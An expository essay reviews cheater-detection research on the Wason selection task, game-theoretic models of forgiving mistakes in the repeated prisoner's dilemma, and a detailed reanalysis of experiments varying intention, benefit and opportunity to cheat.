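# Why people look for cheats more than for honest mistakes, and what that means for machine errors

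## The four-card task and what counts as cheating

The Wason selection task is a short puzzle about checking a rule. The English psychologist Peter Wason introduced it in 1966 to find out whether people look for cases that would disprove a claim of the form "if P then Q", and most people don't. Leda Cosmides is one of the founders of evolutionary psychology, which explains features of the mind by the problems that human ancestors had to solve. In *The logic of social exchange* (1989), she reported that most people find the puzzle easy when breaking the rule would amount to cheating. She took this as evidence that natural selection had given people reasoning procedures specifically for social exchange.

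In later experiments, performance on the same rule dropped again when the experimenters described the possible violations as honest mistakes. If that holds outside the laboratory, people may be bad at checking for unintended errors, including those made by software. How far this conclusion applies depends on what the puzzle asks people to do.

### A rule about biologists

Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, explain the task with the rule "if a person is a biologist, then that person enjoys camping". Each of four cards represents one person, with the person's profession on one side and whether that person enjoys camping on the other. The sides facing up read "biologist", "chemist", "enjoys camping" and "does not enjoy camping". The solver has to name exactly the cards that must be turned over to see whether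 anybody breaks the rule.

P stands for "is a biologist" and Q for "enjoys camping". Only a biologist who does not enjoy camping (P and not-Q) can break this rule, so a card is worth turning over only if its hidden side could complete that pair.

- "Biologist" (P): the back may read "does not enjoy camping", and that would be a violation. Turn it over.
- "Chemist" (not-P): the rule does not cover chemists, so nothing on the back can break it. Leave it.
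- "Enjoys camping" (Q): if the back reads "biologist", the person fits the rule, and if it reads "chemist", the rule does not apply. Leave it.
- "Does not enjoy camping" (not-Q): the back may read "biologist". Turn it over.

The third card can't reveal a violation, though it is tempting to choose, because a camper who turns out to be a biologist would only be an example of the rule. The fourth card is easy to overlook because it doesn't mention a biologist. Most people choose P alone, or P and Q, according to *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange* (Cosmides and Tooby, 2015), a handbook chapter that sums up twenty-five years of this research.

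Cosmides and colleagues put the share of correct answers at 5 to 30% for rules that describe how things are, such as the camping rule. Someone choosing at random among the sixteen possible selections of cards (including "none") would be right about 6% of the time, so the bottom of that range is no better than chance. Familiar subject matter helps little, and people do badly even on "if I eat cereal, then I drink orange juice". Cosmides and Tooby gave 111 college students the rule that anyone with "Ebbinghaus disease", an invented illness, will be forgetful, and 26% chose the right two cards. Training in logic doesn't seem to help either. The chapter cites a 1986 study in which students who had just finished a semester's logic course did no better than students who hadn't taken one.

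The range is rough. Gigerenzer and Hug (1992), in *Domain-specific reasoning*, give 30 to 40% as the usual result for a rule about taking the subway into Boston.

### Rules that ration a benefit

The results change when the rule is what Cosmides calls a social contract, which gives people a benefit only if they meet the provider's requirement. Its template is "If you accept benefit B from me, then you must satisfy my requirement R." For example, a theatre owner lets people hear the symphony if they pay for a ticket, and parents lend their teenagers the car if they fill the tank.

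The requirement doesn't have to involve a sacrifice. Being 21 is no sacrifice for a drinker, and lawmakers who restrict alcohol to people 21 and over gain nothing directly from the drinker's age. They impose the condition because it brings about something they want, in this case safer streets. The rule does need a benefit that somebody controls and gives only to people who meet the requirement.

For the car rule, the two cards to turn over are "borrowed car" and "did not fill up tank with gas". These are again P and not-Q, so the rule has the same logical structure as the camping rule and the Ebbinghaus rule. Yet 76% of the subjects in Cosmides and Tooby's study chose the correct cards for the car rule, against 26% for the Ebbinghaus rule. Across studies, Cosmides and colleagues report that 65 to 80% of people answer correctly when the rule is a social contract and breaking it would mean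 cheating.

Familiarity might explain why people do better with borrowed cars than with strange diseases, so Cosmides wrote rules that no subject could have met before. One concerned a fictional people, the Kaluame: a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In one version, cassava root is a scarce aphrodisiac, only married men have tattoos, and the elders have reserved the root for the married. Subjects play a guard looking for men who break the law. In the other version, the same sentence is an ethnographic generalisation. Tattooed men happen to live where the root grows, and subjects play an anthropologist checking whether the generalisation is true. Averaged over this rule and a second one about the duiker, a small antelope, 75% of Cosmides's Harvard students solved the law version and 21% solved the ethnographic version.

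Gigerenzer and Hug repeated the comparison with 93 students at the University of Konstanz and got 94% and 44%. Their students did about twenty points better than the Harvard students in both versions, which they tentatively attributed to the mathematics teaching in German secondary schools. But the gap between the versions was similar, at 50 points in Konstanz and 54 at Harvard. The gap therefore varied much less between the two campuses than either percentage did, so a success rate for one version means little without the rate for the other.

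The same experiments showed that making the rule a social contract is not enough to get most people to choose the right cards. One of Gigerenzer and Hug's rules came from mountain huts in the Alps, where hikers who stay overnight must bring firewood up from the valley. When subjects took the part of a guard checking on hikers, 89% chose the right cards. When they took the part of a visitor from the German Alpine Association who wanted to find out whether the Swiss club really had such a rule, 53% did. The rule was the same social contract in both stories, but only the guard was looking for cheats.

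### Where the logical answer misses the cheat

Cosmides turned the rule around so that the cards that catch a cheater were no longer the cards that logic picks out. In the versions described so far, they are the same cards, so people might choose them simply because talk of exchange helps them think logically.

Cosmides and Tooby illustrate switching the rule with a pension example. The standard form puts the benefit first: if an employee gets a pension, that employee must have worked for the firm for over ten years. The switched form puts the benefit last: if an employee has worked for the firm for over ten years, that employee gets a pension. An employer who suspects that some people are drawing pensions they haven't earned should check the "got a pension" and "worked eight years" cards under either form. If P is the "if" part of the rule and Q is the "then" part, these cards are P and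 not-Q in the standard form but Q and not-P in the switched form.

| Card | Place in the exchange | Standard rule | Switched rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got a pension | Benefit taken | P | Q |
| Got no pension | Benefit not taken | not-P | not-Q |
| Worked over ten years | Requirement met | Q | P |
| Worked eight years | Requirement not met | not-Q | not-P |

Under the switched rule, the logically correct choice is still P and not-Q, which now means people who worked over ten years and people who got no pension. These cards could show that the firm had failed to pay someone, but not that someone had drawn a pension they hadn't earned. A man who draws a pension after eight years doesn't strictly violate the switched rule, because it covers only people who worked over ten years. To catch him, one has to choose Q and not-P, which is logically the wrong answer.

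In Cosmides's experiments with switched social contracts, about 70% of people still picked Q and not-P, while almost nobody did so for descriptive rules of the same form. Cosmides and Tooby explain this by an inference that applies to exchanges and has no counterpart in formal logic: if taking the benefit obliges you to meet the requirement, then meeting the requirement entitles you to the benefit. On this account, people read the two sentences about pensions as the same agreement, and look for anyone who took the benefit without meeting the requirement.

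Gigerenzer and Hug point out a weakness in the original evidence. When Cosmides switched the clauses of the cassava rule, she also dropped the word "must", because the switched sentence makes little sense with it. The result was "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root". Gigerenzer and Hug avoided this problem by keeping the rule the same and changing the reader's role. Their pension rule had the standard form and required at least ten years of service. Of the subjects who played the employer, 70% chose "got a pension" and "worked eight years". Others played an employee who had heard rumours of violations, and who could lose out if the firm withheld pensions from people who had earned them. In that role 64% chose "did not get a pension" and "worked ten years", which is not-P and Q, and only 11% gave the answer that logic requires. Rules about weekend work and heating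 subsidies produced much the same reversal.

This is better evidence than the switched rules because the sentence and the cards stayed the same and only the possible victim changed. It rules out the idea that social contracts merely make people more logical. But six of the 93 students still followed logic, looking for P and not-Q on every problem, and said afterwards that they had deliberately applied the truth table.

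### Being cheated without a cheater

Cosmides and colleagues define a cheater as someone who takes the benefit offered in an exchange without meeting the provider's requirement, and who does so "by intention rather than by mistake or accident".

The theory depends heavily on the third condition, intention, but not every statement of the theory includes it. The 1989 definition, as Gigerenzer and Hug quote it, describes cheating as a failure to pay a cost that one took on by accepting a benefit, and doesn't mention intention. A debtor who forgets to pay is therefore a cheat under the 1989 definition but not under the later one.

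Suppose a payroll clerk misreads a date and the firm starts paying a pension to a man with eight years of service, who accepts it in good faith. The firm loses the same amount as if he had forged his records. In Cosmides and colleagues' terms, it has been cheated, meaning that it did not get what the agreement entitled it to, but it has not met a cheater. They claim that the mental system behind the good scores exists to identify people who are disposed to exploit a partner, not to keep a tally of losses. The system should therefore respond little to a loss that reveals nothing about anyone's disposition.

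"Intention" also has a looser meaning here. Cosmides and Tooby describe cheaters more generally as individuals "equipped with programs that cheat by design". They compare them to birds that feign a broken wing to lure predators away from the nest. The behaviour is built to deceive, but the bird need not be thinking about deceiving. By analogy, a creature built to cheat could count as a cheater without planning to cheat, though a slip would still not count as cheating.

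### Search, notice, attribute, respond

Dealing with a violation involves four stages, which the literature on cheating often conflates: search, noticing, attribution and response. An auditor at the firm with the pension rule searches when she decides which files to pull. She notices a violation when she sees a pension next to eight years of service in one file, though she could also have noticed it while looking up an address. She then attributes the violation to intent or error by working out whether the man lied about his dates or payroll made a mistake. Finally, she responds by stopping the payments, demanding the money back, or letting the matter go.

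The card task, which Cosmides and colleagues call a "simple information search task", measures only how people search for violations. The instructions tell subjects to look for a violation, but the cards are drawings in a booklet and have no backs, so there is none to notice. In the cheating versions, the story usually supplies a motive too, such as hungry temptation or a rumour that someone has been breaking the rule, so subjects don't have to infer one. The task also ends before subjects can respond to a violation.

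When Cosmides and colleagues write that most subjects "correctly detect violations" of social contracts, they mean that the subjects picked the right two cards out of four. A high score doesn't show that people can spot a liar, because the task contains no liar whose face or story they could judge. It also doesn't show that they would notice a violation without being asked to look for one. Similarly, someone who gets a low score on a story about honest mistakes might still see a mistake at once if it were in plain view.

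The score is all or nothing, which makes it a blunt measure even of search. Someone who turns over P, not-Q and one extra card fails, just like someone who turns over the wrong two. Gigerenzer and Hug published the full distribution of answers, and in the versions without cheating, a substantial share of the wrong ones were P, Q and not-Q, or all four cards. Those people would have found every violator, though they would also have checked some cards needlessly. So part of the drop in scores from cheating to other stories comes from people checking too many cards rather than missing violators, and the headline percentages do not separate the two. Critics also dispute what any of these choices reveal about the mind, as in *A cheater-detection module? Dubious interpretations of the Wason selection task and logic*.

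## Why evolution might favour looking for cheats and not for mistakes

When two people each give up something they value less for something they value more, both end up better off. But someone who takes help and gives nothing back does better still, and if people kept helping such partners, helping would die out. Cosmides and colleagues draw on evolutionary game theory, which is used to work out which behaviours spread when success brings more offspring. In its models, natural selection can sustain exchange only if helpers detect cheaters and switch to partners who reciprocate.

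Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby (2010), in *Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading*, compare reciprocal help between non-relatives with help between relatives. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and helping can evolve if helpers mostly deal with other helpers. Relatives have fairly reliable cues to who is kin, such as having grown up together, but trading partners have to judge each other's intentions, which people can hide or fake. Barrett and colleagues suspect that this is why reciprocal help is so rare between unrelated animals. They also suggest that human cooperation evolved together with the ability to work out what others want and intend.

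If the point of catching cheaters is to avoid dealing with them again, people need to judge the person ("this man cheats") rather than the event ("this pension should not have gone out"). A partner who deliberately failed to repay will probably do it again, but one who failed by accident probably won't, and treating him as a cheat would mean losing a good partner. This is why Cosmides and colleagues expect people to search mainly for violations that may be intentional.

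They contrast this with an economic view, in which people get good at solving any problem that leaves them worse off. On this view, people should be good at finding every violation, because finding one lets them insist on what they are owed, whether or not the violator meant it.

### What a slip costs

Game theorists study such dealings with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives each player 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player scores more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two players who keep defecting get 1 point each per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

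We can use these payoffs to calculate how much a player loses by misjudging a partner. Suppose there is always a 90% chance of another round, so she can expect nine more. If she stops cooperating with a partner who would have continued, and he then stops too, she gets 1 point a round instead of 3 and loses 18 points. If she keeps cooperating with someone who always defects, she gets 0 instead of 1 and loses 9. She therefore loses twice as much by dropping a good partner as by keeping a bad one, and should give up on him only if she thinks it more than two-thirds likely that he is a cheat. The threshold would be lower if she could easily find someone else.

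Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012), in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, make a similar point about reputation. Someone who avoids everyone with a record of letting others down will miss some partners who would have treated her well.

The harm from misreading an accident is easiest to see with tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did last. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 3 points a round until one defects by mistake. The table shows what happens next, with A's points first, and compares it with contrite tit-for-tat, a more forgiving strategy.

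| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two contrite players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both cooperate: 3, 3 | Both cooperate: 3, 3 |
| 2 | A defects by mistake: 5, 0 | A defects by mistake: 5, 0 |
| 3 | B retaliates: 0, 5 | B retaliates: 0, 5 |
| 4 | A retaliates: 5, 0 | Both cooperate: 3, 3 |
| 5 | B retaliates: 0, 5 | Both cooperate: 3, 3 |

The tit-for-tat players go on alternating between 5 and 0, which gives each of them an average of 2.5 points.

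A second mistake restores cooperation if the player who is about to retaliate cooperates instead. If the player who is about to cooperate defects instead, both go on defecting until one of them makes another mistake. With rare, random mistakes, the pair spends a quarter of a long game cooperating, half alternating and a quarter defecting. The average is (3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4, or 2.25 points a round. Rarer mistakes don't raise the long-run average, because the bad spells get longer along with the good ones.

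Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, avoids the feud by giving each player a good or bad "standing". Cooperating puts a player in good standing, and defecting puts him in bad standing unless he was in good standing and his partner was not. A contrite player defects when he is in good standing and his partner isn't, and otherwise cooperates.

When A defects by mistake in round 2, he loses his good standing. In round 3 he regains it by cooperating, while B defects but keeps her good standing because A's defection justified hers. Both are then in good standing, so both cooperate in round 4. Each earns 5 points over rounds 2 and 3, instead of the 6 they would have earned without the mistake.

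Mistakes also affect which strategies can last. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rival can spread once everyone uses it. Earlier work had shown that no fixed strategy is stable in a repeated prisoner's dilemma without mistakes. One reason is that players who always cooperate with each other never see how their partners would respond to a defection, so players who would respond differently can join the population and do just as well. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, shows that stability is possible if there is always some chance of a mistake. Every situation then comes up sooner or later, and a strategy can be stable if it is the best reply to itself in all of them.

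Boyd finds that a modified tit-for-tat meets this condition, but so does always defecting. Mistakes alone therefore don't favour cooperation. Cooperation still spread easily in simulations by Boerlijst and colleagues. They ran 100 populations that began with only defectors, let new strategies appear at random, and set the payoff for defecting against a cooperator at 5.5. Contrite tit-for-tat or something close to it took over in 79 populations, and a related cooperative strategy that also uses standing took over in the other 21.

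### Whether forgiveness requires reading intentions

Cosmides and colleagues cite game theory to support the claim that people who cooperate conditionally do better if they can tell when a failure is due to chance. Their example is *A tale of two defectors* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2003), which models people who decide whether to help someone based on how that person has treated others.

The simplest way to judge reputations is image scoring, in which observers count only whether a person helped. Suppose Ana fails to help someone by mistake, so Ben refuses to help Ana. Observers mark Ben down as well, although he was only turning away someone with a bad record. Panchanathan and Boyd find that image scoring can't support cooperation once people make errors, but a strategy based on standing can. Observers who go by standing excuse Ben because he had a reason to refuse, so they need to know something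 about people's intent as well as their actions.

However, intent here means Ben's reason for refusing, and excusing Ben is different from excusing Ana. Under the rules of Boerlijst and colleagues, a player who defects by mistake loses his good standing just as a deliberate defector does, and must accept retaliation before cooperation resumes.

Some strategies repair mistakes without considering intent or standing. A player of "generous tit-for-tat" forgives one defection in three, so a slip leads on average to two retaliations before one player forgives. A "Pavlov" player cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. After a slip, two Pavlov players both defect once and then both cooperate. These strategies do badly among defectors, where contrite tit-for-tat spreads as well as plain tit-for-tat does. Among cooperators, though, players can get most of the benefit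 of forgiving accidents without judging intent.

A recent model in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the judgement that Cosmides and colleagues have in mind. It simulates players, called Bayesian Reciprocators, who see what a partner did but not what he intended. They know that random errors sometimes replace the intended action. They estimate how likely the partner is to be selfish, altruistic or a Reciprocator like themselves, and they value his welfare in proportion to the chance that he is a Reciprocator.

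If partners are of these three types, a Reciprocator starts with a 50% belief that the other player is also a Reciprocator and 25% for each of the other types. When players simply choose whether to help, and the error rate is 10%, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' formula implies that a single unprovoked refusal raises the probability that the partner is selfish from 25% to about 86%. With an error rate of 30%, it rises only to about 61%, because more refusals are accidents. In most of the conditions they simulated for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Reciprocators outcompeted simpler strategies, and they kept cooperation going at much higher error rates.

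*Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, a review of related models, reports that groups whose members can recognise intentions prevail over groups whose members can't, even if recognising an intention has a downside.

### Forgiving an accident means noticing it first

These models explain why people might distinguish accidents from cheating, but not why they would avoid looking for accidents. In the game that Boerlijst and colleagues analyse, both players learn what the other did after every round, with no loss of payoff for finding out. A Bayesian Reciprocator has to see a refusal before it can estimate whether the refusal was a mistake. The models therefore concern how players explain a violation and respond to it, and mostly assume that they have already found it. Even where recognising an intention lowers a player's payoff, the reduction is for interpreting behaviour, not for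 finding a violation.

A tit-for-tat player would gain by missing an accidental defection, because no feud would follow. But she can't choose to miss only the accidents, because she doesn't know which kind of defection she will find until she looks. If she missed deliberate defections too, a cheat could exploit her indefinitely.

A contrite player does better by noticing the accident than by missing it. If B overlooks A's slip in round 2 of the table, both cooperate in round 3 and B gets 3 points. If B notices the slip, she retaliates, A accepts the retaliation, and B gets 5. Noticing an honest mistake is therefore worth 2 points to her, even though A is a good partner and she has no reason to drop him.

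In the models, much also depends on players seeing each other's moves accurately. If one of two contrite players wrongly believes that the other has defected, the pair fall into the same alternation as two tit-for-tat players and average 2.5 points. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues likewise find that, when players meet only once and learn about each other by watching, errors of perception do more damage than errors of action. Much of this harm comes from seeing defections that never happened, so these results aren't direct evidence that people should search harder. But it is hard to conclude from them that evolution should have made people inattentive to mistakes.

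### What a check is worth

The best reply on behalf of Cosmides and colleagues is that inspecting every debt and every share of food takes time away from other things and may offend honest partners. Cosmides and colleagues argue that a specialised system saves effort by switching on only when there are signs that it will be useful. For cheating, these signs include a rationed benefit, a violator who could gain from breaking the rule, and an opportunity to get away with it. This also answers part of the objection that people can't tell accidents from cheating before they look, because they can often judge from the situation which is more likely.

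The following formula comes from none of the authors named here. It is a simple way to weigh their argument against the economic view:

**Value of a check = chance of a violation × (future losses avoided by exposing a cheater + loss recovered now) − cost of checking**

In an example with invented figures, one file in 50 at the firm with the pension rule contains a pension that somebody hasn't earned. The firm can recover $2,000 from each such case. If the pensioner forged his records, exposing him also saves the firm $8,000 that he would have taken in later frauds.

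If a check costs $100 and the violations are forgeries, each check is worth $10,000 / 50 − $100, or $100. If the violations are payroll errors, the $8,000 drops out, and each check is worth $2,000 / 50 − $100, a loss of $60. At that cost, the firm should look for forgeries but not payroll errors, much as the evolutionary argument predicts. But if a check costs only $20, the firm should look for both, because each check is worth $180 for forgeries and $20 for payroll errors. Whether the violations are intentional changes the decision only when a check costs between $40 and $200.

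An accident removes only the first term in the brackets. The firm could still recover its loss, because a man who drew the pension in good faith was no more entitled to it than a forger, and he may be more willing to pay it back. The first term may also understate what the firm saves by finding an error. Even when nobody is disposed to cheat, the cause of one accident can produce more losses, since a clerk who has misread one date may misread others.

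Krasnow and colleagues, including Cosmides and Tooby, give another reason to think that detection has uses besides avoiding cheaters. In their theory of exchange, someone whose partner has defected can either leave him, or punish him and bargain for better treatment. To bargain, she has to keep track of how well he treats her. She may also want to bargain with a partner who is careless but means no harm.

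So the evolutionary argument needs two further assumptions: that human ancestors could recover little from accidental violations, and that checking for them therefore took more effort than it was worth. Both are plausible for some dealings. For example, someone who has already eaten another person's meat can't give it back, although he can share his next kill. We can't tell from the repeated games how often the assumptions held, because the players see each other's moves without any effort.

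The effort of checking cannot explain why people do worse on the card task when the story is about mistakes, because picking a card takes the same effort in every story. Cosmides and colleagues would have to say that people approach the task with a way of searching that evolved where checking took a lot of effort.

### Accidents on purpose

If people excuse accidents, a cheat can gain by passing off his defections as accidents. In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects once against a partner who excuses him gets 5 points and then 3, for a total of 8 over two rounds. He would have earned 6 by cooperating. Against a contrite player, he gets 5 and then 0, which is less than he would have earned by cooperating. Contrite tit-for-tat deters fake accidents because it punishes real ones too. A Pavlov player is less well protected, because the cheat gets 5 and then 1. That equals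 the 6 points he would have earned by cooperating, and he gets most of them sooner.

McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, argue that cooperation itself creates this problem. When people cooperate only with partners who seem trustworthy, cheats gain by misrepresenting what they have done or what they intend. In the paper's model, natural selection can therefore favour deception, because it makes cheats harder for conditional cooperators to detect. People also can't rely on getting to know a stranger first. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* reports that outsiders could judge to some extent who was inclined to defect, but the people in the conversation could not.

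A better defence is to count each partner's violations. Krasnow and colleagues note that one violation could be a mistake or a misunderstanding, but several by the same person make it more likely that he is disposed to behave that way. Suppose that one partner in ten is a cheat who disguises his defections as accidents and defects in 30% of his dealings, while honest partners defect by accident in 5% of theirs. After one apparent accident, the probability that the partner is a cheat rises from 10% to 40%. A second in the next dealing raises it to 80%, and a third in a row to 96%.

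This defence works only if the victim notices and remembers the apparent accidents. If she overlooks the first two, the third will look like the first, and she will put the chance that he is a cheat at only 40%.

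## Experiments that vary intention, benefit and opportunity

If the evolutionary argument is right, people should search for violations mainly when the search could expose a cheat. To test this, an experimenter has to keep the rule and the possible loss the same while changing what the violators intended, what they stood to gain and whether they had a chance to cheat. The first experiments on social contracts were cruder because their comparison versions removed the whole exchange, including the intention, the benefit, the requirement and anyone who could be cheated.

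### Understanding an exchange without policing it

Gigerenzer and Hug kept the exchange in both versions of the firewood rule and of three other rules. One of these required winners at a tennis club to buy the other players a round of drinks. In one version, the reader was a club member who had heard rumours that winners were breaking the rule. In the other, the reader was a visitor who saw players buying drinks and wanted to know whether a rule required this or they were just being generous.

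Among students who played the club member, 89% chose P and not-Q, compared with 41% of those who played the visitor. The figures were 77% and 46% for a rule that reserved places at a good school for local children, and 77% and 38% for a police promise to release small-time drug dealers who confessed. Over all four rules, an average of 45% of students who weren't looking for cheats chose P and not-Q. The average was about the same, 44%, for the cassava and duiker rules in the versions with no social contract, so recognising an exchange did not by itself make students more likely to choose P and not-Q.

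Each student solved three problems with cheating and three without. On the cheating problems, 67% gave the same answer all three times, but only 28% did so on the others. Since most students changed their approach across the problems without cheating, the gap didn't come from a split between good reasoners and bad ones either.

These results don't isolate intention, because the experiment compares people looking for violators with people trying to find out whether a rule exists. If the visitor finds a winner who bought no drinks, he learns that the club probably has no such rule, whether or not the winner forgot. In the cheating stories, Gigerenzer and Hug treat a rule "deliberately or negligently violated" as a single case, so they don't separate cheats from forgetful players. Even so, Cosmides and Tooby later cited the experiment as having found the effect of intention by a different method.

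The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett addressed the missing question in 1999, in work on intent, incentive and the ability to cheat. Cosmides and colleagues, including Barrett, published experiments on all three in 2010.

### Taking the benefit away

Experiment 1 in the 2010 paper concerns permission rules, which allow an action only to people who have met some condition. Every social contract is a permission rule, but many permission rules, such as office procedures, don't restrict access to anything people want. The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had proposed that people reason well about all permission rules. Cosmides and colleagues predicted that, safety rules aside, people would reason well only when the permitted action was a benefit.

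In one experiment, students at Stanford imagined studying a people in the Kalama Islands who wear volcanic rocks of various colours round their ankles. In one version, the elders had made a law that anyone going out at night must wear a red rock. In a second, the law applied to anyone staying home at night, and in a third, to anyone taking out the garbage. The researchers assumed that students would see going out as a treat, staying home as neutral and taking out the garbage as a chore.

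Twenty-five students solved each version. In the version about going out, 80% chose the right cards, compared with 52% in the one about staying home and 44% in the one about the garbage. Another group read that the Kalama hated staying home and would rather be at the nightly festival, and 48% of that group chose correctly.

The requirement mattered much less than the benefit. In a follow-up at the University of California, Los Angeles, the law required teenagers who loved going out at night to wear a rock, either a pebble or a diamond, when they did. The stories varied whether the teenagers liked wearing it and whether the elders liked them to wear it. In six of the seven versions, between 70% and 76% of students chose correctly. In the other version, an odd law in which the elders required something they hated and the teenagers loved, 50% did. For an abstract permission rule that did not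 ration anything, only 3 of 31 students (10%) chose correctly.

Experiment 2 tested the same idea with an older problem about the department store Sears. When a manager had to approve every sale over $30, 72% of students checked the right receipts. When the manager had to sign every blue inventory form, 48% checked the right forms, and when clerks had to file blue forms in a metal bin, 32% did. Cosmides and colleagues argue that the rule about sales is a social contract because the store controls access to expensive goods and wants to be sure the customer can pay.

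Both experiments had only 25 people in each group, so the differences are uncertain. The significance tests are also one-tailed, so they count only differences in the predicted direction. If the two rules were equally hard, a gap as large as the one between going out and staying home would arise by chance about 2% of the time. For the gap between sales receipts and signed forms, the figure is 4%, or 8% if differences in either direction count. The overall decline across the three Sears rules is better supported.

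Even with the benefit removed, about half the students solved the problem with the rule about staying home, many more than solved the one with the abstract rule. Perhaps some of them saw a benefit in staying home or found the story easier to follow. Neither experiment indicated whether the violators had meant to break the rule.

### Mothers, saboteurs and absent-minded volunteers

In Experiment 3, Cosmides and colleagues gave students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, a longer story in which the reader supervises four volunteers at a local Board of Education. Dover City has an excellent high school because its residents pay high taxes for it. The neighbouring towns are just as prosperous but have refused to spend the money, and one of them, Hanover, has a bad high school. The Board has therefore ruled that any student assigned to Dover High School must live in Dover City. To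 find violations, the correct choice is to turn over the "Dover High School" and "town of Hanover" cards.

Three groups read about the same rule but different volunteers:

- **Cheats.** The volunteers are mothers of teenagers about to enter high school. Each has processed her own child's documents, and rumour has it that they cheated. Here 68% of students (23 of 34) chose correctly.
- **Saboteurs.** The volunteers are angry because the supervisor fired their best friend. They may have assigned students wrongly to make her look incompetent. Here 45% (15 of 33) chose correctly.
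- **Absent-minded helpers.** The volunteers are kind elderly women who have become forgetful and may have made mistakes. Here 27% (9 of 33) chose correctly.

The 41-point gap between the mothers and the elderly women could reflect benefit as well as intention, because the mothers also stand to gain a school place. The saboteurs mean to break the rule but won't get a place by doing so. Comparing them with the elderly women therefore comes closer to varying only intention, although revenge is a kind of gain. That gap is 18 points, or six people, and even in a one-tailed test the probability of so large a gap by chance is 6%. Experiment 3 alone is therefore weak evidence that intention matters.

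A fourth group read about the same assignment rule in a story without the exchange. The story did not say that one school was better or who had paid for it. The Board needed accurate records to decide how many teachers each school should have, and a forgetful secretary, now retired, might have sorted some documents wrongly. Only 10% (3 of 29) chose correctly, close to the 6% expected from guessing, even though sorting mistakes would have left some schools with too few teachers. A fifth group checked whether documents with one code also carried another, and 6% (2 of 31) chose correctly.

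Students did somewhat better at searching for mistakes when the rule was a social contract (27%) than when it wasn't (10%). The numbers are small, but they count against the idea that a story about mistakes removes any advantage a social contract gives.

### Eight versions of one story

Experiment 4 separates the factors properly. Cosmides and colleagues renamed the good school Grover High and wrote eight versions of the story, covering every combination of three cues:

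- **Benefit.** In half the versions, each volunteer has a child about to enter high school, who could gain from a wrong assignment. In the other half, the volunteers have no children in school.
- **Intention.** Either the supervisor has overheard that some volunteers intend to break the rule, or she believes that they are honest but suspects that they have made innocent mistakes.
- **Ability.** In half the versions, code numbers replace the students' names, so a volunteer can't tell whose documents she is handling.

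The Board risks the same loss in every version, because a child from outside Grover City might get a place that the child's parents had not paid for. The 350 students who took part each solved one version.

| Version | Could volunteers benefit? | Suspected violations | Could they easily cheat? | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIA | Yes | Deliberate | Yes | 49 of 77 (64%) |
| BI | Yes | Deliberate | No | 18 of 39 (46%) |
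| BA | Yes | Mistakes | Yes | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| IA | No | Deliberate | Yes | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| B | Yes | Mistakes | No | 10 of 39 (26%) |
| I | No | Deliberate | No | 11 of 39 (28%) |
| A | No | Mistakes | Yes | 9 of 39 (23%) |
| None | No | Mistakes | No | 10 of 39 (26%) |

In total, 95 of 194 students (49%) chose correctly when the suspected violations were deliberate, and 45 of 156 (29%) did when they were mistakes. The first figure is slightly inflated because the version with the highest score had twice as many students as any other. If each version counts equally, the averages are 45% and 29%.

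With the same equal weighting, intention makes a difference of 17 points, benefit 14 and ability 11. All three effects are statistically significant at the 5% level, but the experiment is too small to show that intention matters more than the other two.

The effect of intention also depends on whether the volunteers have a benefit or an opportunity. When they have both, changing deliberate violations to mistakes lowers the score from 64% to 41%. With only a benefit, the score falls from 46% to 26%, and with only an opportunity, from 44% to 23%. With neither, it falls from 28% to 26%, a difference of one person.

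Fewer people chose correctly when the mothers had less opportunity to cheat. When the mothers planned to cheat but the documents carried only code numbers, 46% chose correctly, against 64% when the mothers could see the names. Yet if the supervisor found a violation in the code-number version, she would learn that the safeguard had failed, which seems well worth knowing. Cosmides and colleagues take this as evidence that people search where they are likely to find a cheat rather than wherever a violation would be most informative.

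### Whether the effects add up

Cosmides and colleagues describe the three effects as additive, meaning that each cue raises the score by the same amount whatever else is in the story. They report that the score drops by about 20 points each time a cue disappears. This holds for the first two cues. Students got 64% right with three cues, 44% with two and 26% with one. (The paper gives 46% for two cues, but that is the highest of the three versions, not their average.)

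Removing the third cue made no further difference. If it had lowered the score by another 20 points, the version without any cues would have scored about 6%, but it scored 26%. Even the additive pattern that best fits all eight percentages predicts only 16% for that version. The statistical analysis did not find that the effect of one cue depends on the others (an interaction), but with 39 people in most groups, it could easily have missed this.

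The score may have a floor, because some people will choose P and not-Q whatever the story, as the students in Konstanz who applied the truth table did. If about a quarter of people are like that, the score can't fall much below 26%. But only 10% of students on the same campus solved the school rule in Experiment 3 when it wasn't a social contract, so any floor seems to be higher for this story than for the task in general.

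The scores in the middle of the table do not fit well with the theory's definition of a cheater as someone who takes the benefit on purpose. A mischievous volunteer with no child in school is not a cheater by this definition, and neither is a mother who sends her child to the wrong school by mistake. If the mechanism responded only to cheaters, both versions should have scored near the bottom, but they scored 44% and 41%. Cosmides and colleagues write that cheater detection works with "pinpoint accuracy", but their figures suggest a more gradual response, with more people searching correctly as the signs of cheating accumulate.

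### Less searching for mistakes, but still some

The comparison between BIA and BA is the cleanest test of how people treat mistakes. In both versions, mothers handle their own children's documents, can see the names and could gain a place at the better school. Only the suspected intention differs, and the score is 64% for cheating and 41% for mistakes. A 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 4 to 41 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

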